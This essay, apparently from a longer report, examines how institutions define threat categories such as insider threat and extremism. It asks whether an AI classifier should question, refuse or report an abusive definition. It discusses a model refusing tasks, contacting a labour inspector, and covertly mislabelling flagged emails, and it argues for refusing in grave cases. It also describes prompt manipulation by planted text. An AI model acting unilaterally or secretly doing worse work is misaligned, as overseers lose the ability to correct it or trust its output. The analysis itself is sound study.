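Consistent answers can make an untested measure look better than it is. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Over five runs the scores were nearly identical, with a reliability above 0.99 out of 1. Yet they correlated only 0.03 to 0.18 with the answers the same organisations had given in a survey. The survey is an imperfect check, because it asked how strong a concern was, while the model rated how prominent it was in a text written for regulators. Business associations in particular voiced more concern in public than in the survey. An employer who had a model score staff emails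 for disloyalty would face the same gap between what people write and what they think, and the model might give the same wrong answer every time.

Agreement with human judges is better evidence, though people and models can share a mistake. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the two people were. The model's ratings correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with the human ones, but both sets of ratings correlated only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters had taken negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

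Another study that Pita cites is more worrying for threat categories. Four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, and for ten of the 19 codes the errors varied with who was speaking. The errors were large enough to create a false difference between the groups. A conventional classifier trained on the same human codes had this problem with only one of the codes.

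When a model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that comparing the model's answer with the label can't show which is the case. This matters for anyone who adjusts a prompt until the model matches the labels. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) found that the best prompt improved agreement with human labels by up to 22% over an ineffective prompt for a simple concept, and by up to 65% for a harder one from clinical psychology. That is a large gain if the labels are sound, but if they come from a bad category, the better prompt reproduces that category more faithfully.

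Pita proposes dividing a construct into parts. The model would test each part separately, quote the passage that supports its answer, and combine the answers by a written rule. For data theft, the parts might be that the employee took restricted files, sent them outside the firm and had no permission to do so. If the model wrongly flagged an employee, an investigator could see which part it got wrong. The method wouldn't tell a firm which parts belong in the definition. If a firm counted speaking to a reporter as a threat, the model could still find accurate quotations to show that an employee had done so.

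### Whether a contested concept can be measured

Whether data theft happened is a matter of fact. It's less clear that whether something is extremist is also a matter of fact, and if it isn't, a classifier's extremism label can't be correct or incorrect.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will always dispute the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. The teams' supporters disagree about whether speed or direction matters more. Each side has good reasons, and no general principle can decide between them. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine, even though no argument could settle them.

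Extremism fits his account only loosely. People use his contested concepts to credit someone with a valued achievement, and those who disagree about their meaning still look back to a shared model, as democrats do to a long tradition of revolts against inequality. "Extremist" is an accusation, and hardly anyone claims the label. Still, if an agency defines extremism as the rejection of democracy, its definition is open to the same dispute over what democracy is.

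Gallie also described concepts that are merely confused, where one word covers two ideas that only need separating. The firm's wider definition of insider threat looks like one of these, because it covers both data theft and speaking to reporters. Once the firm separates the two, much of the argument about what "insider threat" means ends, and people can argue about whether to punish leaks.

Even when a dispute over a category's meaning is genuine, an institution can say which meaning it is using. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test works will convince the other that it doesn't. The test's maker must therefore state the underlying theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Jacobs and Wallach likewise require the measurer to say which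 understanding of a construct is in use, but they don't require everyone to agree on it first.

Testers can check a threat category against its stated purpose without agreeing on what extremism is. Meta's stated aim was to prevent real-world harm, so it could have drawn a random sample of the posts it removed for the word "shaheed" and counted how many encouraged violence. If very few did, the ban would have been doing little to serve that aim.

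This reply is weaker when the purpose is vague or self-serving. "Protecting the organisation" could cover almost anything. A firm that openly wanted to avoid embarrassing news coverage could pass most of the tests above with its wider category. It would at least have had to admit that aim, and staff, regulators and courts could then object to it.

Jacobs and Wallach accept that choosing between meanings means choosing between values, and they want people to debate that choice openly instead of hiding it in mathematics that those affected can't follow. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) hope that a clear measurement framework will let people with different perspectives join the debate over what a concept should mean. But joining the debate doesn't give them a say in the outcome. A tester can show employees that their firm's definition of insider threat includes whistleblowers,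 but can't change the definition.

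## The view that threat categories are political and the people classified need a say

A third group of critics thinks employees should be able to influence their firm's definition of insider threat, as well as criticise it. They regard defining a threat as a political act because it determines whom an institution will watch, punish or exclude. Such choices can be political without being partisan or dishonest, and well-meaning people can make them without noticing, at any step in turning an institution's purpose into a model that flags people.

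### Naming a threat

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the political scientist Ole Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is an act that makes it one, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who says "security" claims a special right to do whatever it takes to stop the danger.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson set out the steps of *securitization* in *Securitization Theory*. Someone, such as a minister, a bureaucracy or a pressure group, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts both the description and the remedy, the institution can take emergency measures that people would otherwise refuse. Securitization can fail if the audience is not convinced, and people can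 undo it by returning the issue to ordinary political bargaining.

Suppose a ministry has been overpaying benefits. If ministers call this an accounting problem, officials will send letters and recover the money. But the public may let the ministry search every claimant's bank records if ministers call it an attack on the survival of the welfare state. The ministers may sincerely believe what they say and bear claimants no ill will.

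Such language can also lower a classifier's threshold, which depends on how much worse a missed case seems than a wrongful flag. When survival is at stake, hardly any ratio between the two seems too high. If ministers persuade officials that a missed case is 999 times as bad, an engineer who is only following the stated priorities will set the threshold at 0.001, and the classifier will flag people who are 99.8% likely to be innocent.

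Later scholars argued that securitization doesn't need a speech. According to Baele and Thomson, linking security databases with other databases can lead people to see migration as a threat even though nobody has said so. Similarly, caseworkers at a benefits office might learn to treat claimants as suspects if the office connected its records to a police system.

The theory fits employers less well. Wæver tied the concept of security to the state, and a firm that calls leaks a threat to its survival can't suspend anyone's legal rights. But it can still persuade staff to accept monitoring they would otherwise resist.

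### Choices that disappear into a taxonomy

After an institution has named a threat, someone has to define categories for it. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems, including the international classification of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another, which they call "not bad, but dangerous". The danger is that people stop noticing that anyone made a choice. By 1930, for example, official statistics on causes of death treated an adult's starvation as misfortune and a child's as homicide. This judgement about who must feed whom is defensible, but a reader comparing homicide figures would see only the totals.

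Bowker and Star never found a working classification system that met the ideal of giving everything exactly one category. Suppose a fraud classifier has two labels, "fraud" and "legitimate", and labellers are told to mark every incorrect claim as fraud. The model will then learn to flag people who misread the form. Whoever left out a category for honest mistakes may only have wanted to make labelling quicker. A second agency that buys the model also gets this choice, just as operators who keep Alibaba's default taxonomy get its wording on "illegal assemblies".

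Bowker and Star think that groups with conflicting aims usually shape a category, which also has to work as a tool for describing the world. It therefore doesn't reflect only the interests of the powerful, and a critic can't infer the designers' motives from the finished taxonomy alone.

### Whose categories the labellers apply

Human labellers may not question a bad category, even though they see the awkward cases. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews. In one project, refugees and migrants from the Middle East sorted faces into seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The researchers thought the task was far from straightforward, but the labellers found it easy, and the man running the project said nobody had asked him a question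 about it.

In another project, the client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team tried to guess what the client would want. A reviewer there recalled an earlier job on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. People at both firms described quality as doing what the client expects.

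Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found stronger pressure on online platforms. They collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a firm in Argentina. Under some instructions, workers could be banned and lose their pay for inaccurate answers, meaning answers that differed from the client's. Platform workers could not send feedback to the client. One of them, who labelled hateful posts, said that "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's rules, although a Latino would read it differently. Another client told workers not to label as racist a meme that showed cartoon figures wearing kippahs inside an oven.

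The first client may have wanted to leave room for arguments about immigration. It's harder to think of a good reason for the second rule. In both cases, the workers couldn't raise their objections with the people who wrote the instructions.

A defender of the institution's authority could fairly say that labellers should apply the client's definition, because otherwise each worker's labels would mean something different. But this makes agreement between annotators weaker evidence. If workers lose money whenever they depart from the client's answer, a high kappa may show only that they have all learned what the client wants. Miceli and colleagues stress that none of this requires bad intentions. Examining a sensitive category takes time, and clients often won't pay for it. Miceli and Posada found the platform workers through online groups and personal contacts, so their interviews are better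 evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

### How people change after they are classified

In *Making Up People* (2006), an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls classified people "moving targets" because a classification changes how they act and see themselves. The classification then no longer fits them, and experts revise it. Hacking calls this the looping effect.

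His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become a standard symptom. Patients revealed more personalities when therapists encouraged them to.

A threat classifier could produce a similar loop if its flags led to new training data. Suppose an agency classifies a protest movement as extremist because a few members are violent. Members who fear losing their jobs leave. Those who stay spend more time with the violent members, and some come to share their views. The next set of cases then contains a larger share of violent members, so the retrained model treats membership as more dangerous. Its success on these cases seems to confirm the original category, even though the category helped cause the change. A movement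 might instead expel its violent members to get rid of the label, while the model continues to flag the peaceful ones until someone updates the data.

Hacking's evidence is a set of case histories, none about extremism, so it doesn't show how often this happens. He also doesn't think classifying people is always harmful. He credits school bureaucracies with identifying children who have developmental problems and getting them help.

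### What the critics ask for

These critics want institutions to publish their definitions and explain how they arrived at them, because people can't challenge a category they can't see. Bowker and Star call for classifications that keep visible traces of how they were made. Miceli and colleagues suggest questions that a dataset's documentation should answer, such as whose reasoning lies behind the taxonomy and who settled disagreements over labels. Similar documentation of Meta's ban on "shaheed" would have shown who decided that the word always meant praise.

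The critics also want the people classified to have reasons and a right of appeal. Bowker and Star ask who controls the labels attached to people and whether anyone can remove them. An employee flagged as an insider threat would need to know which part of the definition the firm thinks applies, and to reach someone with the power to clear the record. If the firm had used the case to train its classifier, clearing the record would also mean correcting the label in the training data.

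An appeal usually tests whether a case fits the definition of a threat, without changing the definition. The most ambitious demand is therefore that affected groups help write the definition. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that consulting communities is not enough and that they should have the power to define the priorities, limits and uses of AI.

One argument for this view is that people affected by a category know things its designers don't. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), workshop participants examining how companies label data for content moderation pointed out that if labellers mistake queer content for toxic content, platforms remove it and users lose places where they find community. Similarly, an agency listing signs of extremism could learn from a gun club what hobbyists usually mean when they talk about ammunition, or from a mosque committee what a common religious phrase usually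 means.

People can change the categories applied to them. Bowker and Star recount that the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied it. But gay people were not harming anyone, whereas a threat category usually includes some people who are.

### If every category is political

Calling a category political is not enough to condemn it. If every category favours some point of view, as Bowker and Star say, then a ban on beheading videos and a ban on news that the Taliban are reopening girls' schools are both political.

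Securitization theory has a related weakness. Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". On this definition, officials can't be mistaken about whether a security problem exists. Baele and Thomson explain that the theorists set aside whether an issue is objectively a threat and study how people come to see it as one. Scholars can reasonably limit their work in this way, but an agency has to decide whether a bomb plot is real. Declining to treat it as a threat is also a political choice, and the victims would suffer for it.

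Hacking's account lets us accept that people invent categories without denying that what they describe exists. In 1950 nobody lived as a "high-functioning autist" because the category didn't exist yet, but Hacking thinks it plainly false that there were no such people. Similarly, "insider threat" may be a recent label, but employees stole from their employers long before anyone used it.

The critics' best reply is to accept politics as part of defining a threat and ask who can contest the definition. For Bowker and Star, the moral problem arises when people take the categories of the powerful for granted and policy choices become hidden in technology that others can't inspect. For example, two firms might both count speaking to reporters as an insider threat. One showed staff a draft of the definition, answered their objections in writing and allows appeals. The other bought software with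 the definition already in its settings. Both firms use the same definition, but the first is more likely to find out if it's a bad one.

A category that is open to challenge can still be unfair. Most of the staff, or most voters, may approve a definition that burdens an unpopular minority. The people classified also can't have a veto. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) discusses an earlier account of image-tagging systems, in which the harm is imposing social categories on people "without their awareness, involvement, or consent". Consent may be a good standard for tagging photographs, but a fraud classifier can't depend on it because few fraudsters would agree to the label.

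### Capture and tip-offs

An institution that wants to hear from the people it classifies has to decide who speaks for them. In the 1990s, people who identified as multiracial marched on Washington for the right to choose more than one race on the US census. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. An agency facing a split like this could invite only the side it preferred and say it had consulted the community. Organised groups also have an advantage. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that, without institutional support, participation can be limited to people with time and expertise. Benefit claimants who have never met each other may lack the time and expertise that a trade association has.

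The institution can also use participation for its own ends. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes "participation washing", in which designers use participation to manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. Most participation in AI projects comes after the core design decisions, according to *Participatory AI* (2025). *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted communities, and argues that institutions have become very good at recording what people say without letting it constrain them. These findings concern AI projects in general, but security agencies seem unlikely to do better, since they can cite secrecy as a reason for not listening.

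If a panel of affected people made the final decision, voters couldn't remove the panel if its definition failed. *The Right to AI* accepts that legal accountability may limit participation in areas such as criminal justice. A compromise would be to hear from affected people before labelling starts and require the responsible official to answer them in writing. The official would still make the decision and be accountable for it, but people would notice if the official ignored an objection.

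Publishing a category may also help offenders avoid it. In the nineteenth century, ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca had to wait in quarantine before they could get a clean bill of health. The delay was expensive, and Bowker and Star report that a black market in clean bills soon appeared. Shipowners had a strong reason to end up in the right category, and they needed no secret knowledge to get there.

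An institution can reduce the risk by publishing what it is looking for and keeping its detection methods secret. Telling staff that stealing client files is an insider threat doesn't help thieves, but telling them how many downloads trigger an alert would. The two can't be separated if the definition is also a detection method, like the bank's rule about copying client files in the month before resigning. A thief who knew that rule would copy the files six weeks before resigning. The bank could show the rule in confidence to a staff representative, whom other employees would then have to trust. Or it could define the threat as theft and use the timing only to detect it. It could then keep the timing secret and still tell staff what they might be accused of.

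## The view that a model should question some categories itself

Employees can contest a definition only if they know it exists. A model that applies the definition reads it before flagging anyone, and in a small firm the model may be its only reader besides the manager who wrote it. Some people therefore think a model should object when a category is bad enough. The objection could be anything from a one-line question to a message to the authorities, and an argument that rules out one of these may not rule out the others.

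Suppose a food manufacturer has a model read staff emails and flag "disloyalty". The firm wants to stop employees passing recipes and client lists to competitors, but its definition covers "any communication that could damage the company's interests or reputation". That includes an employee's email to the food inspector about rats in the warehouse, or to a union about unpaid overtime. Many countries forbid employers to punish staff for such complaints, and the manager who wrote the definition may not have thought of them.

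### What a model could do about the definition

The mildest option is for the model to ask, before reading any emails, whether a complaint to a regulator counts as disloyalty. The firm still makes the decision, but someone has to put the answer in writing. A manager who would leave a vague definition in place may hesitate to write that complaints to the food inspector should be included. But classifiers often run with nobody available to answer, so a question raised during an overnight batch of 50,000 emails either halts the batch or goes unread. If the manager does answer yes, the question only produces a record of that decision.

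The model could also mark borderline cases, sending the email about rats to a human reviewer with a note that it may be a lawful complaint. This works well when the employer is careless, but it could be worse than doing nothing when the employer is vindictive, because the notes would help the employer find people who may have complained.

The model could instead tell the firm that the definition doesn't fit its purpose. After a month it might report that 31 of the 40 emails it flagged were complaints about safety or pay, and that none mentioned a recipe or a client. To do this, it only has to compare the results with the firm's stated aim, as an outside tester would, and needs no opinion about workers' rights. But a model that sees one email at a time can't detect the pattern. The comparison also assumes that the stated aim is the real one, and managers who actually wanted to find complainers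 would take the same figures as a sign of success.

Abstaining means giving the complaint no label. Whether that protects the employee depends on how the firm's software handles unlabelled complaints. An employer could flag them all, much as Meta does with ambiguous posts. The firm also has to be able to see that the model abstained. A model that labelled the complaint "loyal" instead would be making a hidden exception to the rule.

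If the model declines the whole task, the firm gets no list, at least until it finds another model or rewords the request. The recipe thief also goes undetected. Declining makes most sense when a task has no legitimate part worth saving, but this task has one. The model could instead refuse to apply the definition as written and offer to look for recipes and client lists leaving the firm.

Finally, a model with access to email could write to a labour inspector. This is the only option that reaches someone with power over the firm, and the employees may never learn they were flagged. But the model can't determine whether the firm's lawyers remove lawful complaints later, or whether the "firm" is a researcher running a test. A mistaken report would expose private emails and accuse real people of breaking the law.

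Someone who thinks the institution alone should set its categories can still accept a model that sends questions, marks doubtful cases or points out a mismatch, because the institution still makes every decision. Abstaining, declining and writing to an inspector are harder to accept because each takes some control away from the institution.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published what they want their models to do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company hopes Claude models will have. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red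 lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. He thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

OpenAI calls an operator a "developer". The entries dated 2025 come from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Treat them like those of a fairly trusted employer, within Anthropic's limits | Follow them unless they conflict with OpenAI's own rules |
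| Unstated reasons | Presume a legitimate business reason if one is plausible, but less readily as the possible harm grows | Give operators broad latitude and assume good intentions (2025) |
| Refusal | Claude may decline on ethical grounds, but must be open about it | Refuse where a rule requires it; otherwise object politely and respect the decision (2025) |
| Surveillance | Weigh freedom from undue surveillance against other values | A company commitment that its models should never facilitate mass surveillance or persecution |
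| Concentration of power | Refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, gain extreme power illegitimately | A company commitment not to allow uses that erode participation in civic processes |

Anthropic illustrates the presumption of good reasons with an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and Claude should make the same kind of guess. The food manufacturer also has a plausible reason, which is to protect its recipes. But losing a job over a safety complaint is a serious harm, so Claude should give the manufacturer less benefit of the doubt. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, generally ranks being ethical above being helpful to operators and users. Claude could therefore decline the task, though no rule settles this case and another reader might conclude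 that a warning was enough.

The guidance on how to decline is more definite. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must not secretly do worse work while implying that this is its best, which rules out quietly labelling the complaint "loyal".

Under OpenAI's approach, the model would be more likely to do the job and raise the problem. The new text warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and Mowshowitz describes a new section under which the model should flag disagreements while supporting human oversight and correction. The model also has some room to stop and ask. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays bills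 automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Reporting an employee for disloyalty seems at least as good a reason to pause.

The red lines may not help the food manufacturer's staff, because it's unclear whether one firm reading its own employees' emails amounts to mass surveillance. In the 2025 version, the red lines also appeared in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model, so OpenAI itself would do much of the enforcement.

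Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the people under review the protection it gives users. In 2025 OpenAI justified giving operators broad latitude by saying it expected those who restricted users too much to be less competitive. That may be true of a chatbot whose customers can leave. But the user of the disloyalty system is a personnel manager, who may be happy with it, and the employees can't switch to a competitor's monitoring. Anthropic forbids operators to turn Claude against the users it is serving, but it only asks Claude to consider other people's interests.

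Anthropic and OpenAI have both rejected letting their models report misconduct to outside parties. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle, for severe misconduct and after other options had failed, but it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and wants Claude to rule it out for now. OpenAI's 2025 text barred the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality and gave whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI leaves such reporting to people, and may refer threats of serious physical harm to the police after human review.

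The deeper disagreement is over whose values a model applies when it declines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If Claude refused the disloyalty task in a thousand firms, Anthropic's view of workplace complaints would prevail in all of them. OpenAI also imposes its own values to some extent, because it chose its red lines. But a short list of prohibitions is easier for an operator to predict than a model's ethical judgement.

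Operators can't rely on either document to describe what a model will do. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Officials who refused

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of people who worked for or donated to Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, and asked for investigations. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. Walters locked it in his safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. The White House had a threat category and an agency able to act on it, but it needed the cooperation of officials who thought the category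 was wrong.

Anthropic makes this argument in Claude's constitution. People who seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other citizens, and AI could remove that need. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, so that refusal can still act as a check on them.

Automation can weaken this check even if the model is exactly as willing to object as the people it replaces. Suppose sorting a list of political opponents would once have taken 200 clerks, each with a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would object is

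1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. If a single model does all the sorting and has the same 2% chance of objecting to the task, the chance is 2%. Real clerks influence one another, and a manager can dismiss a lone objector, so the first figure flatters the old system. Still, a large office is more likely than a single model to contain someone who will talk to a journalist.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, though. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied small-area counts of Japanese Americans that helped the army remove them to camps. Officials have also refused orders that protect people. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Anyone who praises Walters for following his conscience has to explain why Davis shouldn't have followed hers. One answer is that Walters refused to use public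 power against people for their politics, while Davis denied people a right that a court had recognised. A model would need to draw that distinction correctly, often from only a paragraph of instructions.

### What a model can't see

Walters knew who had given him the list, could guess why, and could ask his superior what to do. The model at the food manufacturer receives only a definition and an email. It has no information about whether a lawyer reviews every flag, whether the firm has already agreed the definition with a union, or whether the employee who wrote about rats has been threatening to invent a scandal unless he gets a promotion. The missing context could make the category look better or worse.

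Other people can also exploit a model's willingness to object. A dishonest manager can write in the prompt that the legal department has approved everything. A recipe thief who learns that the model doesn't flag safety complaints can put one at the top of an email to a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 text told models not to let moral or logical arguments in lower-ranking material change how they apply higher-ranking instructions. That rule blocks the thief's trick, but it would also keep an honest employee's email from persuading the model that the definition was unfair.

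Bad categories are rare, so a model that looks for them has the same problem as an employer looking for thieves, in that false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the error rate is low. Suppose 5,000 firms use a model to monitor staff, and 50 of them have an abusive definition. The model objects to 90% of the abusive definitions and, by mistake, to 2% of the others. It will object correctly at 45 firms and wrongly at 99, so about two thirds of its objections will be mistaken. If it objects by asking a question, 99 managers each lose a few minutes, but if it refuses, 99 firms lose a legitimate security tool. The model will also miss the other five abusive definitions and continue to flag staff at those firms.

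Different personnel officers make different mistakes, but a model may repeat the same mistake at every firm that uses it. For example, it might mistake every message to a German works council, an elected body of employees, for contact with a hostile organisation. Anthropic gives this as a reason for caution, since every copy of a model shares the same weights and consistent mistakes add up.

Refusals may also make a faulty model harder to recognise. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers who give a model complicated goals of its own can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. If a model built only to follow instructions refuses, its developers know that something has gone wrong, whereas Claude might refuse the disloyalty task because of sound ethics, a misreading or a flaw in training, and could offer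 an ethical explanation in all three cases. The objection is weaker when the model asks a question instead of refusing, because the firm can answer and the model is still doing its job.

These arguments support a sliding scale, in which a model asks questions when its doubts are slight and refuses only when the harm is grave and the missing context couldn't plausibly excuse it. Given the disloyalty definition, the model should ask a question and probably give a warning. It should refuse a request to list every employee who had written to the food inspector so that the firm could dismiss them, because the purpose is in the instruction. Experiments are needed to find out how well models tell such cases apart.

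### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known clash over an AI supplier's limits was a contract dispute, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

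Amodei argued publicly that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not kept up with surveillance, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting the terms. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarizes the government's case that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

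A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the limits on use to the institution and the laws that govern it. Its defenders can say that voters choose the government and nobody elected Anthropic. Anthropic's reply depends on the gap between what is lawful and what is safe or right, which can be wide when a technology is new.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two to one under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

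Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

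"Supply chain risk" is also a threat category, and the dispute over it resembles the one over "disloyalty". Anthropic says the government stretched a category meant for hostile suppliers to cover a supplier that had openly refused a demand. The government answers that a supplier can endanger an operation without being hostile if it might restrict a system that soldiers depend on. Both readings have some merit, so the definition matters a great deal.

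In this dispute the developer set the limit, and Claude didn't refuse anything. The Pentagon therefore knew the restriction in advance and could negotiate, change supplier or defend its decision in court. It would have had none of those options if a model had refused halfway through an operation, and its worry about suppliers interfering would apply more strongly to a model trained to use its own judgement. But if officials on a classified network broke the contract by using Claude to search through Americans' private data, Anthropic might never find out, whereas Claude would be reading the data.

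## Do extremism and hate-speech datasets measure a shared concept?

To question a threat category, a tester, employee or model needs information about how people built it. Extremism and hate speech are good categories to start with because researchers have published labelled datasets for both, often with the labelling rules, and developers use these datasets to train and test classifiers.

A call to attack a religious or ethnic minority would count as extremism or hate speech under nearly all of the datasets' definitions. The definitions differ on milder material, such as conspiracy theories and insults, which involves most of the hard decisions.

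### How researchers define extremism

Govers, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Down the Rabbit Hole*, reviewed 51 studies that built software to detect extremism, radicalisation or political hate speech. They searched research databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2015 and July 2021, screened 251 results, and added some studies from the bibliographies of those that passed. They included only studies of social media, and if the software analysed language, the posts had to be in English. Their figures therefore describe academic research from that period, not the systems that agencies and platforms run.

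Only ten of the 51 studies considered explicit rules or legal frameworks when defining hate speech. The others relied on an assumed common understanding or reused the labels of an existing dataset. Most researchers used "extremism" and "radicalisation" interchangeably and treated both as hate speech by people attached to a political organisation.

The choice of targets narrowed the concept further. According to the review's detailed section, ten of the 13 extremism studies it covered (77%) targeted Islamic extremism and five covered far-right groups, with some covering both. The review's summary applies the 77% only to American studies, which may be a slip. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) repeats the figure as a fact about American research.

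Govers and colleagues call the imbalance Islamophobic, but a count of targets can't show the motive. Islamic State published magazines that researchers could use as ready-made examples. Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing* that the European Union funded several projects on detecting extremism online between 2015 and 2018, when the jihadist threat was at its worst. Whatever the reason, a classifier trained mostly on jihadist examples may learn to treat Arabic religious phrases as warning signs and miss a neo-Nazi who uses none.

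Researchers who do define extremism often define it differently. Torregrosa and colleagues define it as a movement "contrary to the democratic and ethical values of a society". *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) defines it as ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. Dong and colleagues count a post as extremist if it contains a threat of violence, praise for violence, prejudice or hostility towards a group, fabricated misinformation, or support for a known extremist organisation. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes an extremist as someone with "vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy".

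The British government's 2024 definition of extremism covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either.

Three invented posts show how much these definitions differ. The answers below are based on a plain reading of each definition, and a labelling team might decide some of them differently.

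| Definition | Peaceful call to replace elections with a monarchy | Made-up story that a rival party burned ballots | Call to attack a minority's homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torregrosa and colleagues | Extremist | Only if it serves an anti-democratic movement | Extremist |
| de Kock and colleagues | Not extremist | Not extremist | Extremist |
| Dong and colleagues | Not extremist | Extremist | Extremist |
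| Lane and colleagues | Extremist | Not extremist | Possibly "terrorist" instead |
| British government | Only if the ideology rests on violence, hatred or intolerance | Only if it promotes such an ideology | Extremist |

Only the call to attack people's homes is clearly a threat under every definition, and even that may be labeled differently in one scheme. The ballot story matters most in practice, because supporters of any party can spread a lie about an election, and a classifier trained on Dong and colleagues' labels could flag anyone who does so as an extremist.

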